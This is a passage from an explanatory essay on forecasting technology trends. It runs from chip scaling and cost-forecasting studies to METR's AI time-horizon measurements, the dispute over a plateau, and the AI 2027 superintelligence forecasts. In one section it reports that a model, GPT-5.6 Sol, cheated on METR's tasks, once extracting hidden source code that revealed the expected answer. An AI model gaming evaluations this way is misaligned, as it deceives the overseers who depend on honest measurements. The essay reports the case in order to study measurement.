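where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it takes per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed. For decades, engineers shrank each transistor to 0.7 times its previous length and width about every two years, which halved its area. Capacitance and voltage also fell to 0.7 times their previous values, while clock speed rose by a factor of 1.4. Power per transistor therefore fell by about half (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 = 0.48). A chip could hold twice as many transistors, run them 40% faster and produce no more heat than before.

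Voltage stopped falling in the early 2000s because transistors at lower voltages leak too much current when switched off. With $V$ constant, the same step leaves power per transistor almost unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.98), so a chip with twice as many transistors produces about twice as much heat. Chip makers kept the extra transistors and gave up the extra speed.

Clock speeds rose even faster in the 1990s than before, so the past data showed no sign that growth would stall. Growth in the airspeed record, by contrast, had been slowing for sixty years before it stopped. But engineers who understood the heat problem did expect clock speeds to stall. In 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that chips would soon produce as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor if designers carried on as before.

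By some industry estimates, the cost per transistor has hardly fallen since about 2012 because new factories became so expensive, though chip makers dispute this. Judging by Intel's Poulson and Apple's M3 Max, the number of transistors per chip doubled about every 2.2 years between 2012 and 2023, close to the old pace. Modis reports that Moore expected the trend to end around 2015, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. Both dates were too early, at least for the number of transistors.

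Calculations per dollar also kept improving, because designers found better uses for the transistors. Graphics processors do thousands of simple calculations at once, and AI chips reduce the work in each calculation by using less precise numbers. Kurzweil had predicted that the sixth paradigm would be three-dimensional chips. This has happened in memory, where manufacturers now stack more than 200 layers of cells, but most processors still have a single layer of transistors. So far, computing has continued to improve mainly through changes within the fifth paradigm, and companies have had to put far more research into each doubling.

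### What distinguishes computing from aviation

Heat limited the speed of both aircraft and processors, and engineers then improved other things. The main difference is how well those improvements could substitute for more speed. Many computing jobs can be split up, so a thousand slow processors can do the work of one that is a thousand times faster, whereas adding aircraft doesn't shorten a passenger's flight. Users have noticed the end of rising clock speeds in computing jobs that can't be split, such as those where each step needs the result of the one before.

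The second difference is whether each improvement had drawbacks. Until the early 2000s, a smaller transistor was faster and cheaper and used less power, so nearly every buyer wanted it. A faster aircraft was louder, burned more fuel and cost more, so fewer buyers wanted each increase in speed. A trend is safer to extrapolate when the next gain makes a product both better and cheaper.

The choice of measure also affects the comparison between computing and aviation. Clock speed is comparable to the airspeed record, and both have stalled. Calculations per dollar are more like the cost of flying someone a kilometre, and both have improved, though computing has improved far more. Comparing calculations per dollar with the airspeed record favours computing, because it sets value for money against peak performance.

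### Testing old trends against what happened

Individual cases can only suggest explanations. To test how reliable trends are, researchers have made thousands of forecasts from old data and compared them with what happened later.

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested how well six formulas predicted costs, using cost and production data for 62 technologies. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. For each technology, they fitted the formulas to the early years only and predicted the later ones. Wright's law gave the most accurate predictions, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

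Wright's law and Moore's law forecast costs almost equally well because production itself tended to grow exponentially. If every doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, and production doubles every three years, then costs fall by 20% every three years, and both laws give the same forecast. If production growth slows, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. The data mostly come from periods of rapid growth, so they can't show whether time alone brings progress.

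Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong forecasts based on past cost trends usually are. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The rate of decline varied widely, from 57% a year for DNA sequencing and 39% for transistors to 2% for milk. For each technology, they chose past years as starting points, took the average yearly change in cost over the five years before each one, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

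They assumed that each year's cost equals last year's cost, plus the usual trend, plus a random shock, all on a logarithmic scale. The shocks are permanent. If a factory fire makes a product 10% more expensive than expected, the next forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't assume a return to the old line. Under this assumption, the average squared error $t$ years ahead is

$$\hat{K}^2\,\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

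Here $m$ is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and $\hat{K}$ is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. The first term in the bracket, $t$, comes from new shocks, which accumulate every year. The second, $t^2/m$, comes from error in the estimated trend, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. The fraction in front accounts for $\hat{K}$ also being an estimate.

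With $m = 6$, which requires seven years of cost data, the bracket is 3 + 9/6 = 4.5 for a three-year forecast and 6 + 36/6 = 12 for a six-year forecast. Doubling the forecast horizon from three to six years therefore multiplies the variance by about 2.7 and the typical error by about 1.6. New shocks and the misjudged trend contribute equally to the variance at six years, and the misjudged trend contributes more beyond that. With 30 yearly changes instead of six, the bracket for a six-year forecast would fall from 12 to 7.2.

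Suppose a product costs $100, its cost falls by about 10% a year, and a typical shock is also about 10%. The forecast is $74 after three years, with a typical range of $56 to $97. After six years, it is $55, with a range of $35 to $86. A forecaster can be fairly confident that the product will get cheaper but much less confident about how cheap it will be.

Farmer and Lafond found that the formula worked well once they allowed for good and bad years coming in runs, which makes long-range errors larger. Some trends in their data did break, but they concluded that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

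They also found that faster trends are noisier. On their fitted line, a technology that improves as fast as transistors did has yearly shocks of about 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, four times as large as in the example. With $m = 6$, a three-year forecast would then typically be too high or too low by a factor of three, although the expected improvement over those years is only about 4.5-fold. This is a reason to be cautious about any fast trend with only a few years of data.

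In 2018 Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law with data on 51 products and found that it worked reasonably well there too. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared trend-based forecasts of energy costs with expert forecasts. The trend-based forecasts were more accurate, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology in the study.

### Forecasts that levelled off too early

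Solar power shows how wrong projections can be when they assume a plateau too soon. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency's main projection was 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. For years afterwards, the agency's central projections showed annual installations staying near their current level, while actual installations kept rising. The agency says these are scenarios based on existing policies, not forecasts. But governments and companies used them for planning, and a scenario that assumes no new policies will miss any growth that depends on such policies.

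Projections of solar costs also underestimated progress. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from energy models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

Extending the trend in solar prices would have done much better, though it would still have overestimated the price. Farmer and Lafond report that solar modules had become about 10% cheaper per year since 1980 and cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. At that pace, the price would have reached about 27 cents in 2024, but wholesale prices that year were around 10 cents. They also gave a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, which now looks very unlikely.

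Some forecasters expected the growth of solar power to plateau because subsidies were expensive, silicon was briefly scarce, and grids have trouble with power that disappears at night. These obstacles were real, but manufacturers and governments got around them faster than the forecasters had assumed. Identifying obstacles to growth is therefore not enough to predict when it will slow.

Solar is also the favorite example of people who trust trends. Official forecasts for nuclear power were too optimistic, and Farmer and Lafond note that experts underestimated American nuclear costs by about a factor of three for several decades.

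### The technologies missing from the data

The evidence that trend forecasts work well comes from technologies that somebody thought worth tracking. Farmer and Lafond say they chose their data mainly by availability. Many of their series are for chemicals because a consulting firm published a book of chemical prices in 1972. A technology that improves for a few years and then fails usually leaves no long price series, because nobody keeps selling it.

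Suppose 100 new technologies get cheaper quickly for six years. Half then keep getting cheaper, and the other half stall and disappear from the market. A researcher who later collects long price series will find mostly the 50 that continued and conclude that early trends nearly always last. But a trend picked at random at year six has only a one in two chance of continuing.

Dropping 13 of the 66 technologies adds to the problem. Farmer and Lafond removed them because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, which a forecaster in the middle of that period couldn't have known. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. The choice makes sense for a study of technologies that improve, but it means the error formula applies to a technology we already know will keep getting cheaper overall.

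The researchers found that leaving out various parts of the data made little difference. This is reassuring about the technologies in the database, but the check doesn't cover those that were never included. The researchers also expect better data to make the forecasts more accurate, because some products, such as televisions between 1950 and 1970, changed so much that their prices are hard to compare.

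Their results also cover only cost. They studied unit prices, such as the price of a kilogram of plastic or a watt of solar capacity, because those prices were available and comparable. Their data could include the cost of an airline seat but not the airspeed record. The method therefore applies most directly to forecasts of computing costs. Forecasts of AI capabilities depend on a different kind of measure, with a much shorter history.

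## The dispute over the curve of AI task length

The best-known chart of AI capabilities, which METR has extended since 2025, shows the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. People who expect superintelligence soon often cite its exponential trend. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve had already passed its inflection point.

### How METR measures a time horizon

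To measure the length of a task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful times, a researcher estimates the length. The tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, and a computer can check the results.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

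$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which $p$ is one half. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $h$ is about 12 hours and $\beta$ is about 0.6, so the curve gives a 91% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 80% at 70 minutes, 66% at four hours and 30% at 48 hours.

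This S-curve describes a single model. Whether horizons follow an S-curve over the years is a separate question.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and the model usually works for less time than that. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success at 12 hours is an average, and its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

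METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January and recalculated the doubling time. It was 196 days over the whole series, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow less than fourfold at the 196-day rate and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

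Some of the speed-up came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The table shows the January estimates in minutes.

| Model | Released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
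| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

### The Wharton case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using METR's results on the old tasks. They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had tried a logistic curve in its 2025 paper and found an inflection point far in the future.

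We can also roughly estimate where the fitted curve levels off from its inflection date, because a logistic curve is then halfway to its ceiling. The date falls between the releases of o3 (94 minutes) and Grok 4 (109 minutes), so the halfway point is about 100 minutes and the ceiling is about 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for the slowdown. Since September 2024, AI companies have trained models to reason step by step before they answer. In their second model, reasoning multiplies the ability that a system has without it:

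$$h = \gamma_1 B(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 R(d)\bigr)$$

$B$ is base ability and $R$ is reasoning ability. Each follows its own logistic curve in the release date $d$, and $R$ is zero for systems that don't reason. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. In the fit, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability.

Because the two abilities multiply, one can sustain growth as the other levels off, much as successive paradigms do in Kurzweil's account of computing. Growth ends when both have levelled off, unless a new technique arrives. Ge and colleagues leave others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come.

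This is a better argument than the single curve because it includes a cause of growth and a condition for it to continue. But without a rule for what counts as a breakthrough, someone can explain any later growth by saying that a new technique must have arrived.

The paper compares five curves by their mean squared error, the average squared gap between a curve and METR's estimates. Taking the square root converts this error back to minutes.

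| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues say that this comparison, which seems to strongly favor the plateau, isn't fair because they fitted the curves in different ways and tested them on the same data they had used for fitting. They write that data alone can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, and that they consider both plausible. They say their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

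### Minutes and logarithms

Ge and colleagues chose the single logistic curve to make the errors in minutes as small as possible. METR chose its exponential to make the errors in the logarithm of the horizon as small as possible. The difference matters a lot when the horizons range from seconds to hours. Suppose a curve is 50% too high for three of the models:

| Model | METR's estimate | Curve | Squared error in minutes | Error in doublings |
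|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 7 | 0.58 |
| o3 | 94 | 141 | 2,209 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 259.5 | 7,482 | 0.58 |

The three errors are equal on the logarithmic scale, but in squared minutes the newest model's error counts about a thousand times as much as GPT-4's. A curve could predict twice GPT-4's actual horizon and add no more to the total squared error than it would by missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 3%. The few models from 2025 therefore almost completely determine the logistic fit.

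The logarithmic scale suits these data better because METR's uncertainty is proportional to the horizon. Its 95% intervals are 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, roughly a factor of two in each direction for both. A five-minute error is therefore large for GPT-4 but negligible for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. However, the logarithmic fit gives GPT-2's performance on tasks lasting a few seconds as much weight as the latest model's performance on tasks lasting hours, which is a weakness.

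The error table also favours the logistic curve because it has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic curve can never fit much worse than the best exponential if both minimise the same error. The row for flexible curves shows that the table is weak evidence about shape. These curves can bend in many more ways than an exponential, yet their error is larger than that of METR's exponential, because Ge and colleagues fitted them to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks and not to the horizons.

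Still, the scale didn't fully explain the slowdown they saw. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling per 200 days, and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the rate fell to one per 320 days. But this evidence depended on which model came last. METR had published its estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the paper, and Ge and colleagues didn't include it. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the rate was one doubling per 100 days.

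METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, based on the same older tasks, was also well above the curve's ceiling of about 200 minutes. The estimate alone doesn't refute the ceiling, because its 95% interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

METR's stronger reason against using a logistic curve is that early data can't determine the ceiling. METR also says on its tracker that a logistic curve is a poor fit because there is no sign of a slowdown, but one with a distant ceiling would fit well.

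### What happened after the forecast

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the paper, and later corrected the model's horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. These horizons are about 3.6 and at least 4.8 times the logistic curve's ceiling. Alexander put the Wharton forecast first in his Astral Codex Ten list of plateaus announced too early.

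The comparison needs an adjustment because METR measured both models on its new tasks. Switching to these tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase for any model in the January table. If the switch raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same percentage, its horizon on the old tasks would be about 460 minutes, still more than twice the ceiling.

METR made the correction on 3 March. Its software had included a penalty on steep success curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat (METR, 2026). For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes includes the correction.

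These results refute the single logistic curve with its ceiling near 200 minutes, but they don't fit the seven-month exponential either. A doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives less than four hours for February 2026, which was also much too low because growth had become faster than the long-run trend.

The model of base ability and reasoning is harder to dismiss. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattened only after that. The forecast was also too low by February, but results from February and May can't show whether growth slowed after July. Even if this forecast also fails, growth could still plateau at a horizon of a week or a year.

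### Why the series became hard to read

METR needs tasks that the best models often fail, and it was running out of them. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the enlarged set was nearly saturated. Since May, the tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

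The March analysis shows how much a horizon near that limit depends on details:

- **The choice of tasks.** About 15% of the tasks are public. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks at which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.
- **Failures on easy tasks.** METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to nine hours, although the altered results were better. The formula expects almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few of them flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point outwards.
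- **Noise in human times.** METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore probably shorter than they look. Correcting for this could cut the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

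Most of these alternatives would lower the recent horizons, but they stay inside METR's wide confidence intervals.

There were also too few tasks at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the time horizons of the best models of 2025 fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could have trained its models for them, even by accident. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the group of people METR timed as small and biased.

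Not all of these problems would affect the growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth rate is wrong only if the error changes with task length. Fithian (2026) found this kind of distortion in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's new tasks, the best models made most of that easier increase between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so the chart exaggerates how much they improved in those years.

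Cheating made the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
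| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. When it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its capability testing on just five tasks, including an AI research contest and a test of conceptual reasoning.

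*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

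This is evidence against a general plateau in the second half of 2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes another METR study that supports this conclusion, in which METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. It also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the study properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

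### Percentages and Epoch's index

Most AI benchmark scores are percentages, which flatten near 100% even while an AI system's time horizon keeps doubling. In a simple model, a system fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, and halving that rate doubles its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. As the horizon doubles from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%.

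Real AI systems don't fail at a constant rate. If they did, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. Some tasks are difficult for AI for reasons other than length.

The model also helps explain why, as Ord warns, an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on such tasks, not infinite intelligence. A system with an infinite horizon might still be unable to learn continually, learn from few examples or think creatively. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computing power.

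A model's score can also come close to 100% under some test conditions but not others. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with specialised software around the model, but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The higher score leaves almost no room to measure further progress, so researchers need harder tests.

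The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the limit by combining many benchmarks on one scale with no maximum. When models reach the top of an easy test, harder ones still separate them, and scores from models that have taken both show how the tests compare. The best score on Epoch AI's index was about 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rise of about 14 points per year.

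This roughly straight line is consistent with exponential growth in horizons. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points per year, the horizon would double about every 130 days. But the line's straightness depends on Epoch's choice of scale, so it is weak evidence that ability itself grows exponentially. It is better evidence that progress on benchmarks hasn't slowed, since a plateau would flatten the index.

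Naam's main objection is that none of this measures ordinary work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks their staff give to AI. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task. Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. That could explain a constant gap, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would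 hide some of the progress.

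## From a trend line to a forecast of superintelligence

No chart of chips, benchmark scores or task lengths has a line marked "superintelligence". To get from a chart to a forecast, someone has to argue that:

1. some measure of AI progress has grown steadily,
2. the causes of that growth will last long enough for the measure to reach a certain level, and
3. a system at that level would be superintelligent, or would soon produce one that is.

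Past data can directly support only the claim about steady growth. Whether the growth lasts depends on supplies of money, chips, electricity, data and new ideas. The claim about the level depends on what the measure stands for, which a longer or smoother curve can't show. If a child learns 3,000 new words a year, we can estimate when her vocabulary will match a professional novelist's, but not whether she will write a good novel.

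### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

The best-known appeal to trend lines is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that expecting this only required "believing in straight lines on a graph".

He estimated that the computing power used in training and the efficiency of algorithms each grew about threefold a year, which multiplies to roughly tenfold. He then added the gains from giving models tools and time to think. By his comparison, AI went from a preschooler's level to a clever high-school student's in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He argued that another jump of that size would bring it to expert level by the end of 2027. Many copies of AI systems working as researchers could then do a decade's work on algorithms in a year or less, and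 he expected superintelligence to follow.

His forecasts of the inputs have held up well. He expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to draw about a gigawatt, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts. It is too early to check his date for an automated researcher.

But the lines on his graph support only part of the argument. They project how much computing power a future model will have, and the argument relies on the comparison with schoolchildren to predict what the model will be able to do with it. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and still fail at puzzles that a child finds easy, so it wasn't at any one school level. The last step, from automated researcher to superintelligence, isn't on the graph. It is the loop Good described, and it depends on how quickly research gets harder.

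### From time horizons to automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to spell out those missing steps. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years was nearly all correct, although he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and it did so in 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

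The group's current model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, has three stages.

**Automating coding.** The model starts with METR's time horizons and extends them to an "automated coder", a system that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Someone has to guess what horizon that would take. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's guess was tasks that take a person a year, at 80% reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the gap is 10.7 doublings. A rough calculation shows how much the date depends on the other assumptions:

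| Assumption | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 4 months | September 2029 |
| The same, but the job requires a three-year horizon | March 2030 |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | May 2032 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, and each later one takes 10% less time | May 2028 |

In the actual model, growth can also slow as chips, money and staff become scarcer, and speed up as AI helps with the research. The model runs thousands of simulations with different values for each uncertain number.

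**Automating research taste.** Besides writing code, AI researchers have to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. The group calls this skill research taste. An automated coder makes experiments quicker to set up, but the chips to run them on are still limited. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes all the human researchers unnecessary.

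**The intelligence explosion.** What happens next depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median estimates, it doesn't, and if better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of his simulations, the doublings get faster. Growing chip supplies also help, so 26% of the simulations go from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. In others, progress slows until the company gets more computing power.

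In the model, an AI system counts as superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, it is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. The forecast is weakest at this stage because the model tracks how good AI is at AI research, and the group says it translates this into other abilities only very roughly. It has no data on whether an AI that is brilliant at AI research would also be a brilliant surgeon or diplomat. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for this last stage than for the date of the automated coder.

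### How the forecasts have moved

The group's first model, from 2025, predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The new model predicted this would happen three to five years later, mainly because the old one had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The forecast dates then moved earlier during 2026. The first two rows below come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), and the last two from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

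| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | even odds before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The forecast changed in April mostly because of METR's data. New models stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

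By August the group wanted to rely less on horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

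The starting value for uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A starting value of 1.04 would put the date at April 2030. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. But he had chosen the threshold for each method himself, and the AI Futures Project admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their views.

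The November forecast followed METR's study of Anthropic's internal data. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi found it odd that so many people were surprised, since staff at the AI companies had been saying the same thing for months.

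These forecasters have rightly changed their dates as new evidence arrived, sometimes to earlier and sometimes to later. But one study of one company moved the forecast by more than a year, and outsiders can't see the most important evidence from that company. The date could easily move back by as much.

The group also grades *AI 2027* itself. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later note raised this to 75%. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. By August, some predictions had proved wrong. China hadn't merged its AI projects into one, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had assumed.

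This is a much better record than most predictions about AI have, even considering that the forecasters graded their own work. However, the graded part of the scenario mostly continues existing trends. The part in which automated research leads to superintelligence was set in 2027, so the grades provide little evidence about it.

### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, is the most detailed criticism of the original 2025 model. It is mainly about a curve to which the forecasters had given a probability of about 40%. On this curve, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. When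 someone started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

The model also failed when titotal ran it backwards. It implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up research by only 3 to 30%.

Finally, titotal drew six curves through roughly the same data, each with a plausible story behind it. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from mid-2026 to never. METR's later measurements rule out the two fastest curves, which predicted that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by mid-2026. One of the two was titotal's reconstruction of the original *AI 2027* curve, using one forecaster's median estimates.

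AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several mistakes. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved one version of the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. It also cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the model's failure when run backwards came from a bug.

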